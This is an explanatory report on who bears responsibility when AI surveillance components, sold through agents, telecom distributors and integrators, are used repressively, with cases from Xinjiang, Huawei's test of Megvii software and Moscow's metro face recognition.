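# Responsibility for repressive uses of AI components sold through resellers and system integrators

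## The parts of a surveillance system and the firms that supply them

Police forces and security services in much of the world use artificial intelligence to recognise faces, read number plates and search their own records. They rarely buy a whole system from one maker. The cameras, face recognition software, servers and AI models come from different firms, often in several countries, and reach the police through agents, distributors, telecom companies and contractors who assemble them. When the police then use the system to track down protesters or monitor a minority, it is hard to say which of these firms shares responsibility for the harm, and which laws could have stopped the sale.

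Local authorities in China usually buy surveillance equipment through a third party, according to ChinaFile's *Cameras and Software*, which draws on about 76,000 procurement notices for cameras, tracking software and related equipment. The third party wins the contract, buys the equipment and provides it to the authorities. The makers are unlikely to install it themselves, and their names generally do not appear in the first public announcement, though researchers sometimes find them deep in an addendum.

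### From the camera to the police file

A camera in a surveillance system only has to produce a usable picture. The US National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) reports that almost all security cameras record a scene without detecting the faces in it, which typically makes later recognition less accurate. The most common cameras in the Chinese notices were also general-purpose models, mostly of 2 to 4 megapixels, and ChinaFile notes that the authorities can run automated analysis on pictures from standard cameras if the resolution is good enough. A camera maker therefore cannot tell from its own product whether the buyer means to recognise anyone, but it may learn more from the size of the order. Officials in the town of Shishan, in Guangdong province, set a standard under which full coverage of key public spaces would take more than 33,000 cameras, or 100 per square kilometre.

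Recognition software does the next part of the work, in three steps. A detector finds the woman's face in the frame, straightens it and shrinks it to a small square, sometimes only 112 pixels on a side. A feature extractor, today usually a neural network, then turns the pixels into a template, which is a list of numbers. The developer has trained that network on labelled photographs of many people, anywhere from tens of thousands to tens of millions, so that two pictures of the same person give similar lists despite changes in lighting, pose or age. Last, a comparator measures how far apart two templates lie. For templates a = (a₁, …, aₙ) and b = (b₁, …, bₙ), one possible measure is the straight-line distance

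√((a₁ − b₁)² + … + (aₙ − bₙ)²)

and another is the angle between the two lists. Developers generally keep the exact method secret. The software converts a small distance into a high similarity score, and each developer has its own scale: 0 to 1 is common, but the National Academies also cite one that runs to 19,000. A score is not the percentage chance that two faces belong to one person, although users sometimes read it that way.

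Specialist developers normally sell these steps as one product, and the market is crowded. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs public accuracy tests. *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*, from the trade news site Biometric Update, reports that developers have submitted more than 350 algorithms to one of these tests and lists Paravision, Cloudwalk and Innovatrics among the most accurate.

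The police supply a database of stored templates, each with a name or other details attached. The system compares the woman's template with these and alerts an officer if any match scores above a set threshold.

Another layer of software, the platform, links the match to other records. Some of the Chinese notices specified a function that lets an officer pick several images of one person from a "snapshot library" and then draws that person's route on a map. One notice, from Liaoning province, called for a camera that could link faces with bodies, number plates and vehicles. CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, describes a connection in India between facial recognition data and a nationwide database of criminal records. Over time, matches can add up to a dossier of a person's activities and associations, and the National Academies note that this has already happened under some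 authoritarian regimes. Analytics vendors also sell forecasting software for these platforms. It analyses arrest records, social media posts or travel data and may flag individuals as likely suspects.

Chip makers and server makers supply the hardware for a surveillance system, though ordinary processors can usually handle the matching itself. For many years developers delivered face recognition only as a software library, which the customer installs on its own machines. Some now sell it as a cloud service, in which the customer uploads images to a remote data centre.

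A language model, a kind of AI that reads and writes text, can run on top of the platform and turn an officer's typed question into a database search, or translate and summarise thousands of messages. Its developer may sell access to it online. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download and run its trained parameters, so the developer may have no dealings with the police or their contractors.

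### Verification and identification

Verification checks a face against one claimed identity, as a passport gate does. The National Academies phrase the question it answers as "Are you who you claim to be?" Identification searches many stored faces for a match, without a claimed identity.

The same software can do both verification and identification. Most identification programs compare the new template with every stored template and sort the results, which amounts to repeated verification. A sizable minority use faster indexes that do not go through the whole database. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) required developers to show high accuracy in the one-to-one tests before they could enter the one-to-many tests. The American vendor ROC (2025) advertises top marks for its algorithm in both. A developer that sells a library for passport gates has therefore often also sold most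 of the software needed to search a database for a face. The buyer has to add the database and choose a new threshold.

The default threshold in NIST's one-to-one results allows one false match per million comparisons between strangers, which is negligible at a passport gate. But if every comparison in a search of 12 million stored faces carried the same risk, the average search would return about 12 strangers (12,000,000 × 0.000001). Users who want automatic alerts therefore have to set a higher threshold.

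Criminal investigators often set no minimum similarity score. The software then returns the most similar faces whether or not the person is in the database, and a human reviewer decides whether any of them match. The National Academies calculate that a reviewer who wrongly accepts 1 per cent of strangers has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of making at least one mistake in a list of 50 strangers.

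The accuracy of face recognition depends heavily on the picture. With cooperative subjects and standard photographs, the leading algorithms of 2023 found the right entry in 99.9 per cent of searches of a 12-million-person mugshot database. Street images are harder to match. In a NIST test that included pictures of one of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombers, every algorithm found him from one surveillance image, but none did from another that was blurred, shadowed and taken from above. The firm that positions and lights the cameras can therefore affect the result as much as the firm that wrote the algorithm.

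### One sale through three firms

In a hypothetical example, Alder is a component vendor, a firm that makes one part of a system. It writes a face recognition library and sells licences for 2,000 cameras to Birch, a distributor in another country. Birch is a reseller, a firm that sells on another firm's product. It sells the licences to Cedar, which has won a contract to build a camera network for a city. Cedar is the integrator, the firm that combines Alder's library with cameras, servers and a platform from other vendors and makes them work together.

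Cedar hands the finished system to the city's police bureau. The bureau is the end user, the body that operates the system, and many documents call it the operator. The end use is the purpose for which the bureau operates the system, which according to Cedar's contract is to find missing people and stolen cars. A year later, the bureau loads photographs of people who attended a peaceful protest into the system.

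| Who | What it knows at the time of the sale | What it can still change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Alder, component vendor | Birch's name, the number of licences, perhaps the country of delivery | Updates, support and renewals, but not a copy that runs offline with no expiry date |
| Birch, reseller | Cedar's name and address, perhaps the project | Whether to fill Cedar's next order |
| Cedar, integrator | The police bureau, the stated end use, the camera sites, the databases it has to connect | Settings, repairs and new connections, while its maintenance contract lasts |
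| Police bureau, end user | All of this, and whose faces it will store | The database, the threshold and the end use |

Alder would be more directly involved with the bureau if it sold recognition as a cloud service. The images would then pass through computers that Alder or its hosting company controls, and Alder could close the account. But if Cedar had opened the account in its own name, Alder might not know that the bureau was using it. Sending police data to a vendor also creates a risk, because only the contract limits what the vendor may do with the images.

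Real sales sometimes have fewer links. CIVICUS reports that in Phuket, Thailand, the government contracted a British company to provide a smart city system with video analytics and a connection to international databases of wanted persons. A supplier in that position knows its customer and much of the end use when it signs the contract, so it cannot use a chain of resellers as an excuse.

### What makes a use repressive

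The hypothetical bureau kept the same cameras and software when it loaded the protesters' photographs. A state body uses a system repressively when it watches, identifies or punishes people with it in violation of their human rights, often because of their politics, journalism or minority status.

*The right to privacy in the digital age* (2021), a report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, derives three tests for interference with privacy from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference. The first test, legality, requires a law that permits the interference and specifies in detail the precise circumstances in which it is allowed. The interference must also be necessary for a legitimate purpose. Finally, it must be proportionate, which includes using the least intrusive option available and leaving the essence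 of the right intact. Searching one street's footage for a kidnapping suspect under a clear statute could pass these tests, but scanning everyone at a peaceful march would probably fail even if a statute allowed it. A 2024 United Nations toolkit for police rules out using facial recognition to identify or track peaceful protesters, according to Biometric Update's *UN says law enforcement should not use biometrics to surveil protestors*.

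Many surveillance systems lack an adequate basis in law. Researchers who examined smart city projects in 11 African countries, with Huawei and Hikvision among the suppliers, found that almost none of the countries had dedicated laws on public cameras, facial recognition or AI, according to Biometric Update's *Smart city projects in 11 African countries reveal major digital authoritarianism risks*. But a domestic law does not by itself make surveillance legitimate. In their *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Peaceful Assembly* for a 2026 UN study, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee and two Hungarian co-signatories objected to the extension of facial recognition to every petty offence. They said the change let the authorities capture and keep the biometric data of peaceful demonstrators who had done nothing wrong.

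Police can also use the same equipment lawfully, and democracies are still debating its limits. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published in November, announced plans for a statute on police facial recognition and an independent oversight body. INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups, reports in *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes* that British police already use the technology without primary legislation, with permanent cameras in Croydon since October 2025 and children as young as 12 on watchlists. The article also argues that face matching is only as safe as the database behind it.

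*Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, published in October 2026 by the London campaign group Privacy International, finds abuses under both democratic and authoritarian governments. Its cases range from facial recognition in Brazil, the United Kingdom, Israel and the Occupied Palestinian Territories to spyware in the Gulf states. The group also holds that some technologies are disproportionately intrusive by design and that nobody should use them, so it disputes the idea that everything depends on the user. This view would place more responsibility on the makers. It fits spyware, which can secretly give access to everything on a person's phone, better than a camera or a general-purpose face recognition library.

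### Three kinds of export control

An export control requires a seller to get a government licence before sending a product, software or technical knowledge abroad. Many export controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military or security uses. A list-based control applies to specified items, while an end-user or end-use control depends on who will receive the item or what it will be used for. A catch-all control is an end-use control that can cover unlisted items, typically once the exporter knows of the forbidden use or the authorities have warned the exporter about it. Licensing decisions under these controls do not automatically take human rights into account. A 2022 report by the United Nations human rights office argued, with hacking tools in mind, that controls which explicitly do so can be a powerful way to prevent abuse. In the invented sale, a list that included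 face recognition libraries would cover Alder's shipment to Birch regardless of what Alder knew about the buyer. The other controls depend on facts about the police bureau that Cedar has but Alder may never see.

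## Sales through agents, distributors and telecom companies

American makers of police technology often do not bid for Chinese government contracts themselves. *The Role of US Technology in China's Public Security System*, a 2022 study by Haver for the security firm Recorded Future, describes how companies from mainland China, Hong Kong and sometimes the United States sell the products instead. Typically, a maker authorises an agent to sell its product in a certain market. When a police bureau publishes a tender, the agent bids for the contract or supplies another firm that does. The winner delivers the product, and the bureau later pays the maker, the agent or an outside firm to maintain it.

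### From the trade fair to the repair contract

Agents can meet police customers at trade fairs. China's Ministry of Public Security, which leads the country's police, has hosted a police equipment exhibition every two years for about two decades. Haver counted at least 52 likely appearances by US-linked companies between 2002 and 2020. Some companies apparently took part themselves, while agents represented others. At the 2010 fair, at least 20 firms from mainland China and Hong Kong offered foreign police technology as agents.

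Ryan Technologies, a distributor run from Santa Barbara, California, has sold forensic and security products in China since the 1990s. Its Beijing company appears in at least 144 procurement records from 2008 to 2022, including 103 as the winning bidder. Most of its customers were police agencies. In April 2015, for example, the criminal investigation bureau in Tianjin chose it to supply an American DNA analyser.

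The police sometimes choose a brand before anyone bids. In 2017 the Tianjin procuratorate, the city's prosecution office, wanted a system for sharpening blurred video from Cognitech, a Californian company, and had to explain why it would not consider other products. In a public document, it cited four engineers at police institutions who agreed that the system was clearly superior. The office also noted that the system had played an important role in the response to the July 2009 protests and riots in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, the region in China's far west that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs.

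In September 2020 the Urumqi police's criminal investigation unit selected a local company, Xinjiang Kehua Hechang, to supply 2.73 million yuan (about $420,000) worth of DNA kits and other consumables made by the American company Thermo Fisher Scientific. The local company was to get them from Thermo Fisher's subsidiary in Shanghai.

Maintenance contracts can be better evidence than the original purchase documents. Haver found no police tender for buying Enstrom helicopters, an American brand under Chinese ownership, but the Chongqing police said in a March 2022 maintenance notice that they had bought some in 2013 and 2016. Police in Hainan province listed an IBM server in a 2019 maintenance tender for a platform that issues early warnings about "key persons", a police term for people under special watch.

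The maker's own staff sometimes do the repairs. A police DNA laboratory in Fujian province hired Thermo Fisher's Shanghai subsidiary, saying that the maker had entrusted the work to nobody else. But the contract often goes to a third party, and the maker may then have no contact with the police. *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China's surveillance state brick by brick* (Kang, 2025), an Associated Press (AP) investigation, found that contracts to maintain existing IBM, Dell, HP, Cisco, Oracle and Microsoft products were still ubiquitous in Chinese policing. Some of the contracts from 2025 were for the police systems that track the Yangs, a farming family in Jiangsu province who have protested for 16 years against the seizure of their land.

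### IBM's i2 software and its agent Landasoft

Kang also traced how an American program, i2, reached the police in Xinjiang. It helps investigators analyse large collections of records and displays the connections it finds between people and events. IBM bought i2 in 2011 and licensed Landasoft, a company in Shanghai, to sell it to the Chinese police. According to leaked emails and marketing posts, IBM's Chinese agents sold i2 throughout the 2010s to police units, including some in Xinjiang, and to the Ministry of State Security, China's secret police.

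Landasoft then developed a competing product. In April 2015 it presented software resembling i2 at a closed exhibition in Xinjiang, where Nureli Abliz, an engineer then working for the regional government, saw it. In an email, a Landasoft project manager described the platform as "developed based on i2". Other leaked messages describe how employees copied i2 and adapted it to the Chinese market. The new product used a data visualisation system that i2's developers had created. In the autumn of 2015 Landasoft signed contracts with the Xinjiang police.

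Its software powered the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which the authorities in Xinjiang used to pick out people to investigate. The software took data from a central police database, compiled a dossier on each person and attached tags such as "went on pilgrimage" or "studied abroad". Officials questioned the people it had tagged, worked out risk scores and decided whom to detain. They often started from 100 points and deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, being Uyghur, and the like. The software also alerted the police when a person it had flagged went out at night or repeatedly went online.

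In 2017 the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in a single week, and the police detained most of them. Parida Qabylqai, an ethnic Kazakh pharmacist, was sent to a camp in 2018 after the system flagged her for visiting her parents in Kazakhstan. The software was unreliable. At one point Landasoft's engineers rushed to fix a bug so that the authorities could release hundreds of people whom the system had classed as high-risk. According to Abliz, superiors nevertheless told officers that the system's targets were "absolutely correct".

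Some evidence about the platform comes from outside the leak. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's app. Haver cites the group's 2019 investigation, which found that the system treated signs such as "not socializing with neighbors" as suspicious. Haver also found Xinjiang procurement documents that mentioned the platform as late as December 2021.

### IBM's reply

IBM told AP that it cut ties with Landasoft in 2014 and has barred all sales to the Xinjiang and Tibet police since 2015. It said its records contain no sale of i2 to Xinjiang's Public Security Bureau, and that it did not know of any dealings between Landasoft and that bureau. The company said it had complied with all past and present laws, sanctions and US export controls.

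IBM described past relationships it may have had with any Chinese government agencies as "old, stale interactions". It said it did not know of anyone abusing older systems today. It added that any such misuse was "entirely outside of IBM's control", was not something IBM had contemplated decades ago, and did not reflect on the company now. Landasoft did not respond to AP. The Xinjiang government denied large-scale human rights violations and said it uses surveillance against terrorism and crime without targeting any ethnicity.

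IBM's statement about its records and AP's account of the sales could both be true. If Landasoft bought i2 licences and resold them, IBM's books might list only Landasoft as the customer. IBM ended the partnership before Landasoft signed its 2015 contracts and before the mass detentions began in late 2016, which supports part of IBM's defence. A ban on new sales of i2 would not have stopped a former agent from selling its own copy.

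But IBM knew that the Chinese police were the intended market, since it had licensed Landasoft to sell to them. An IBM advertising pamphlet from August 2009 cited the riots in Xinjiang and offered technology to "ensure urban safety and stability". The 2015 ban covered only two regions. The Associated Press' *Detailed findings from AP investigation* describes an IBM presentation, apparently from 2018, which named the internet police in Shanghai and Guangzhou as users of i2. That same year, IBM held a conference in Beijing to promote the software.

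IBM was much more involved in designing the police system in an earlier project. In 2009 it worked with Huadi, a state-owned defence contractor, on the second phase of the Golden Shield, the national programme to digitise policing that also led to a lawsuit against Cisco. Huadi's blueprint included the words "Consolidate Communist Party rule". IBM suspended business with Huadi in 2019. A company that helps to design a police system has more reason to expect how it will be used than a company whose former agent copies its product.

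### How far the leaks support the story

AP's reporters spent three years on the investigation. Kang (2025) explains in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* that it began with more than 20,000 internal Landasoft emails and a large database, which the freelance journalist Yael Grauer had obtained from an intermediary who feared retribution and declined to be identified. The reporters searched for the phone numbers in the material and compared its contents with public information. They found in Chinese corporate records that Landasoft was an IBM reseller, so that finding does not depend on the leak. To reconstruct how the software worked, they used internal documents, a leaked copy of the program and interviews with 16 former police officers, officials and engineers from Xinjiang.

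The Golden Shield blueprints came from a different source, a whistleblower who took them out of China. Three outside experts judged the blueprints authentic, but their verdict does not cover the emails.

The emails are strong evidence of what Landasoft's employees believed they had built, because people writing to colleagues have less reason than people writing a brochure to boast that their product is modeled on famous foreign software. They are weaker evidence of how much code Landasoft copied, which could only be established by comparing the two programs. Because they come from the agent, they also cannot settle what managers at IBM knew.

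AP also collected hundreds of presentations, flyers and social media posts, some from the companies themselves. An advertisement can show that a company saw the police as customers, which matters when the company later says it did not foresee police use. It does not prove that a sale took place, and salespeople may exaggerate what a product can do.

### Telecom companies as distributors

Telecom companies have become important distributors of surveillance equipment inside China. In *Monitoring the Frontier*, a September report for the Washington research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) studied government purchases in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. Police bureaus were the main buyers and were acquiring AI-enabled biometric technology. The projects relied largely on domestic distributors, especially the three largest telecom companies: China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom.

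A telecom company can provide the data lines, storage and control centre that a camera network needs. In *Digital Surveillance in Tibet*, a study for the Foundation for Non-violent Alternatives in New Delhi, Namgyal (2026) found that the Tibetan branches of China Mobile and China Telecom build and maintain the communications infrastructure behind police cameras and monitoring platforms. Private engineering and technology firms work with them to buy, install and maintain the equipment. A component maker at the start of such a chain may receive an order from a phone company that also buys servers for millions of ordinary customers, and the order need not mention the police.

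*Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), an earlier C4ADS study, reports that China Telecom's subsidiary in Xinjiang runs at least four data centres in the region. The subsidiary has active contracts with the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a paramilitary organisation that governs cities, runs companies and provides policing. The United States has sanctioned both the Corps and the subsidiary's parent company. Kondi reviewed about 420,000 government-approved projects but selected the subsidiary partly for its size and defence ties, and warns against generalising from the case. The study also examines a school's surveillance contract in Yanqi. It says it is extraordinarily difficult to ensure that a chip stays with its declared buyer after the sale.

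The dataset for *Monitoring the Frontier* contains 346,298 procurement records, as Tatlow and Feng (2026), in *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"*, reported for the magazine Newsweek. They gave the following breakdown, which adds up to 900 more than that total:

| Area | Records | Period |
|---|---:|---|
| Inner Mongolia | 165,940 | December 2013 to January 2026 |
| Xinjiang | 112,077 | September 2020 to April 2025 |
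| Tibet | 41,729 | July 2019 to June 2025 |
| Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps | 21,572 | until April 2025 |
| Hong Kong | 5,880 | December 2019 to April 2025 |

Most of these records have nothing to do with surveillance. To find those that do, C4ADS searched for 165 Chinese terms, such as "facial recognition" and "big data", and flagged records that contained at least two. *The Paper Trail of Repression* (Introvigne, 2026) quotes the group's reasoning that a single term may appear in an unrelated contract. For its own earlier dataset, ChinaFile combined a list of surveillance terms with a list of the public bodies responsible for watching public spaces. ChinaFile's method leaves out buyers that are not on its list, while the C4ADS filter can miss a police contract with a very short description.

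The C4ADS filter flagged 368 contracts in Xinjiang, or about 0.3 per cent of the region's records. Police bureaus were the listed buyer in 55 of them, about 15 per cent, though they may still have been the largest group of buyers. The leading supplier, Xinjiang Zhixiang Technology, had 14 contracts, followed by China Mobile's Xinjiang branch with ten and CCS Public Information Industry with seven. Together these three held only about 8 per cent of the flagged contracts. These counts don't measure the contracts' value, and a telecom company with ten large contracts could matter more than dozens of small dealers.

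### More Chinese makers, but still some foreign ones

In 2022 Haver found that Chinese police bought American products mainly because some performed better than Chinese ones and others had to work with equipment that partner agencies already used. In Xinjiang, the authorities favoured Chinese hardware even during the crackdown, but engineers told AP that they could not replace foreign software, partly because the existing systems were American.

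Sales of American technology slowed considerably from 2019, after sanctions and public outrage over Xinjiang. Chinese companies built on the American products or replaced them. *Monitoring the Frontier* reports that China now has a large domestic industry, which includes the world's biggest makers and exporters of surveillance equipment. Hikvision and Uniview remain major manufacturers of the equipment in the C4ADS records despite US sanctions. As this industry grows, controls that target only named foreign manufacturers cover less of the trade, so Kondi recommends additional measures against distributors and end users.

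Police bodies in Xinjiang were still buying foreign products in 2022. Between January and mid-May of that year, they bought at least 248 drives from Seagate and 233 from Western Digital, both American companies. Only 32 of the Seagate drives were surveillance models, so many of the others may have ended up in ordinary office computers.

Some foreign companies also sell to the police through their own subsidiaries. Tatlow and Feng, citing C4ADS, write that the Hong Kong police paid over $10 million in 2021 and 2023 for systems that identify people by fingerprints and palm prints. The supplier was Thales DIS Hong Kong, a subsidiary of the French group Thales. The sales followed the 2020 security laws, which criminalised vaguely defined acts such as "collusion with foreign forces". Tatlow asked Thales about its policy on repressive states but had received no answer by publication. Because the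 sales did not go through a reseller, Thales knew who the end user was.

### What a tender can prove

A tender records what a public body wants to buy, but it does not prove delivery, because the body may cancel the purchase or accept a substitute. In August 2021, for instance, a prison of the Production and Construction Corps announced the winner of a contract that included 30 surveillance drives. The product list allowed Seagate, Western Digital or Toshiba. Because the announcement also mentioned a specific Seagate model, Haver suggested that the prison may have chosen Seagate, but could not be certain.

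An award notice is stronger evidence because it names the winning firm and often the price. A maintenance tender is stronger still when it lists equipment already in use. The best check is to compare these records with evidence from other sources. Namgyal did this for Kirti Monastery, a heavily policed Tibetan monastery in Sichuan province, comparing county police procurement records with publicly available images and documenting a surveillance tower in September 2024. Such images can confirm that the police built something but rarely show who made the software.

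Many purchases leave no public record. C4ADS acknowledges that Chinese government websites may omit the most sensitive contracts, and it treats comparisons between regions as indicative only. ChinaFile found supplementary documents for only about 600 of the 3,108 notices in its dataset and assumed that it had failed to collect some others, so its counts are probably too low. Missing documents make component vendors especially hard to identify, because their names may appear nowhere else. Tender counts can also be too high, because they include projects that were never completed.

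### Where the vendor could have known more

IBM's best opportunity to learn about the end users came when it licensed Landasoft as an agent. It could have required Landasoft to report every police bureau that bought i2, but it is unclear from AP's reporting whether it did. This would be harder for a maker whose agents sell to many kinds of customer, but the maker could still ask for the end user's name when an agent orders a product mainly for police work.

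Vendors could also learn from public notices who was buying their products. Thermo Fisher said in February 2019 that it would stop selling equipment in Xinjiang, but 19 months later the Urumqi police chose a supplier for Thermo Fisher DNA kits. The winning bid announcements named both the police unit and Thermo Fisher's subsidiary. The company might have argued that its promise covered only equipment and not the kits, which are consumables. Its sales ended in Xinjiang in 2021 and in Tibet in 2024, according to the Associated Press.

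Repairs and repeat orders bring the seller back into contact with the police after delivery. Ryan Technologies advertised that it services most of the products it sells, which "allows us to monitor the use of the product long after the sale". If that is true, the makers Ryan represents could have asked it to report who was using their products and for what.

Ending a partnership also removes a source of information. After 2014 IBM no longer had a contract under which it could question Landasoft, which kept what it had learned about i2. In 2018, while the detentions were under way, Landasoft opened accounts with the cloud services of two other American companies, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, hoping to offer more cloud products to its police clients. Amazon said Landasoft used very limited services for a brief period, and not for the software in the Xinjiang crackdown. Microsoft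 said Landasoft had used a self-service portal, which closed in 2021, and that any Landasoft data was deleted. A self-service customer can start work without speaking to a salesperson. A routine check in 2018 might have shown only that Landasoft was a software company in Shanghai, since AP did not publish the contents of the leaked emails until 2025.

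## Components built into another company's system

IBM's agents sold i2 to the Chinese police under the product's own name. Other components reach the police inside a product that carries a different company's name. The component may be a chip, a recognition algorithm, a cloud service or an AI model. Anyone who searches procurement records for the component's maker may find nothing, and the maker may not know that the product has police customers.

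### How a part becomes someone else's product

Suppose Alder, the recognition vendor in the invented sale, licenses its library to Dogwood, a camera maker, instead of selling it through a distributor. Alder sends a development kit, a package of code and instructions that lets Dogwood's engineers call Alder's functions from their own software. Chip makers offer similar kits for their processors. The licence can restrict what Dogwood may build, but Alder cannot easily check what Dogwood's customers do with the finished product.

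The two companies then test whether their products work together. Engineers install the library on Dogwood's servers, try each function and record whether it passes. This record can later be important evidence because it shows which functions the testers had seen.

If the test goes well, Dogwood bundles the library with its cameras and servers and sells everything under its own brand. A police tender can then specify Dogwood's product, or ask for equipment that works with it, without mentioning Alder. Cedar, the integrator, wins the tender, installs the system and connects it to the police watchlists. Cedar can later add another algorithm or replace Alder's.

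By this point Alder may know Dogwood well, having trained its engineers and fixed their bugs. If Dogwood pays a fee for each camera, Alder also knows how many cameras Dogwood sells. But Alder may know nothing about the police bureau. A chip maker often has less contact with Dogwood, which can buy the processors from a distributor as a stock item.

### Huawei's test of Megvii's software

In January 2018 Huawei, China's biggest technology company, tested face recognition software from the Chinese developer Megvii on its own equipment. *Huawei / Megvii Uyghur Alarms* (2020), by IPVM, an American company that researches video surveillance, made the test report public. IPVM found the report on Huawei's European website, although Huawei had marked it confidential. Huawei deleted it shortly after IPVM asked for comment.

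Huawei provided the cameras, servers, storage, network equipment and cloud platform for the test, and Megvii provided the recognition software. The system ran on Tesla P4 graphics processors from the American chip maker Nvidia.

Huawei's testers verified dozens of "basic functions" of Megvii's software. These included a "Uyghur alert" and a function that determines a person's ethnicity from the face, and the testers marked both as passed. Huawei representatives signed the document, according to the Washington Post account in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Huawei tested facial recognition software that could identify minorities*.

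An alarm of this kind only estimates whether a face looks Uyghur and sends an alert if it does. Unlike identification, this does not require a stored photograph of the person, so the software can single out someone the police have never heard of solely because of their ethnicity.

Huawei replied that the report was "simply a test" and that the system had "not seen real-world application". The company said it supplied only general-purpose products and no custom algorithms. A week later it added that it does not develop or sell systems that identify people by ethnic group, and that it was investigating. Megvii said its products "are not designed or customized to target or label ethnic groups", but would not discuss the document on the record. China's Foreign Ministry called IPVM's article slander.

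The document supports Huawei's statement that another company wrote the algorithm. But Huawei's own staff tested the alarm and recorded that it worked, so the company could not plausibly claim that it had no way of knowing about the alarm. Megvii's denial is harder to reconcile with the document, because the testers listed the alarm as a basic function of Megvii's software, not an extra ordered by a customer. Megvii's account of its safeguards was also unreliable on one point. Its share prospectus named an executive of the French company Schneider Electric as a member of its AI ethics committee, but he told IPVM that he had declined the invitation.

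It remains unclear whether any police force used this combination of products. Huawei's online marketplace offered a Megvii face recognition product and mentioned a joint compatibility test, but gave too little detail for IPVM to match that test to the leaked one. After the leaked test, the two companies also announced three commercial surveillance systems, but ID Tech Wire, a trade news site, could not establish how these systems related to the test. IPVM had identified a dozen Chinese police departments that used software to detect Uyghurs, so there was a market for the function.

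Nvidia's role is the least certain. IPVM could not determine whether Nvidia knew about this use of its chips, which were freely available, and IPVM's article contains no reply from the company. In a September 2017 blog post, Nvidia advertised that its Tesla P4 made Huawei's video management product perform 22 times better. Nvidia therefore knew, four months before the test, that its chips were in a Huawei video product, but this does not show that it knew about Megvii's software or the alarm.

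### Moscow's camera network

In May 2022, police stopped Andrey Chernyshov, a bank employee, in a Moscow metro station as he was going to an anti-war protest. Officers told him the metro's facial recognition system had flagged him because of his political activism. Police detained him again later that day, and several more times before he left Russia.

Masri (2023) reviewed more than 2,000 court cases for the Reuters article *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent* and found that the city's cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Most of these arrests followed demonstrations in 2021. After the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, police also began detaining people before they could protest. OVD-Info, a Russian monitoring group, counted at least 141 such detentions that year. Masri interviewed 29 people whom police had stopped in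 the metro, and all but one had understood from the officers that facial recognition had flagged them. Police held them for 10 minutes to 18 hours and charged none of them.

These interviews make the link between the technology and the harm unusually strong, but it is much harder to say which vendor's product flagged a particular person. Until 2022, the public knew of only one algorithm supplier, the Russian company NtechLab. Then the BBC Russian Service found contracts on the state tender website that named others, as reported in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *BBC Russian Service uncovers algorithms used in Moscow's facial recognition system* (2022). The system started with three algorithms, from NtechLab, VisionLabs and Tevian. The city later added Kipod, made by Synesis, a company that security forces in Belarus had relied on to identify protesters in 2020.

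The vendors' replies to Masri show how little a supplier may know, or may be willing to say, about how its product is used. A VisionLabs executive said the company supplied Moscow through a third party, which he would not name. He knew that the city's camera system and the metro's voluntary face payment system used the company's technology, but said he was not aware of other uses in the metro. Yet in December 2022 the city's transport department had announced that Sfera, its video analytics system, used VisionLabs technology. At least 14 of the people Masri interviewed said officials had mentioned Sfera when detaining them. NtechLab said that the metro had stopped using its software as of 2022, and that customers manage the software independently. It cited a non-disclosure agreement when asked about the rest of the city.

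Masri also found that at least three of the four vendors had used American chips with their algorithms. Nvidia's website described how NtechLab and VisionLabs used its graphics processors. According to a document on Intel's website, Synesis had tested Intel technology in 2019 and was using its processors to improve Kipod "for law enforcement". The document was still there in October 2022, almost two years after the European Union and Britain had sanctioned Synesis for its role in Belarus.

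This evidence connects the chip makers to the vendors, but not to particular servers in Moscow. A developer may train an algorithm on chips in its own offices, while the customer runs the finished program on different ones. The VisionLabs executive described Nvidia's processors as the industry standard for training. Masri did not identify the chips used to search for Chernyshov's face, and stressed that there was no suggestion that Nvidia or Intel had breached sanctions.

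The chip makers Nvidia and Intel both said they had halted shipments to Russia in March 2022 and could not always know how customers used their products. Nvidia described its work with NtechLab and VisionLabs as a brief engagement that had ended before the invasion. Intel said its Russian sales had gone through distributors for more than a decade. But Russian customs records list at least 129 shipments of Nvidia products through third parties between April and October 2022, at least 57 of which contained graphics processors. At least $457 million worth of Intel products arrived in the same period. The records do not show that any of these chips went to the police. Nvidia said it would stop dealing with any customer that broke US export law, and Intel said it was looking into the matter.

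American government agencies had also helped the algorithm vendors show the quality of their products. All four vendors took part in NIST's accuracy tests, and NtechLab won $40,000 in contests run by a research arm of US intelligence. NIST said that taking part did not imply its approval.

### Moscow since 2023

The system has grown since Masri's investigation. *Online gig work is feeding Russia's surveillance machine* (2024), from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism (TBIJ), put the number of cameras at about 200,000. The cameras filmed people mourning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in early 2024, and at least 19 mourners were picked out by the cameras or in other images. TBIJ also found that gig workers in the global south had unwittingly done work that powers the technology. These workers are also suppliers in a sense, but they had even less chance than a chip maker to learn how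 their work would be used.

Leaked budget documents suggest that the Kremlin wanted NtechLab's software for openly political purposes. According to VSquare, an investigative news outlet, the presidential administration planned to spend more than 80 million roubles a year on a licence. The project's purposes included checking people for "destructive and/or disloyal behavior".

In June 2026 the EU sanctioned IPJSC NTK, the holding company of NtechLab, which the EU had already sanctioned. In *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/1485* (2026), the Council of the European Union found that NTK had worked with Moscow's information technology department to develop the system, and that the Moscow police had used it as "a tool of repression" against journalists, activists and peaceful protesters. If the Council is right, NTK did more than license a finished program to a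 customer that managed it alone. The Council did not mention the chips in the listing.

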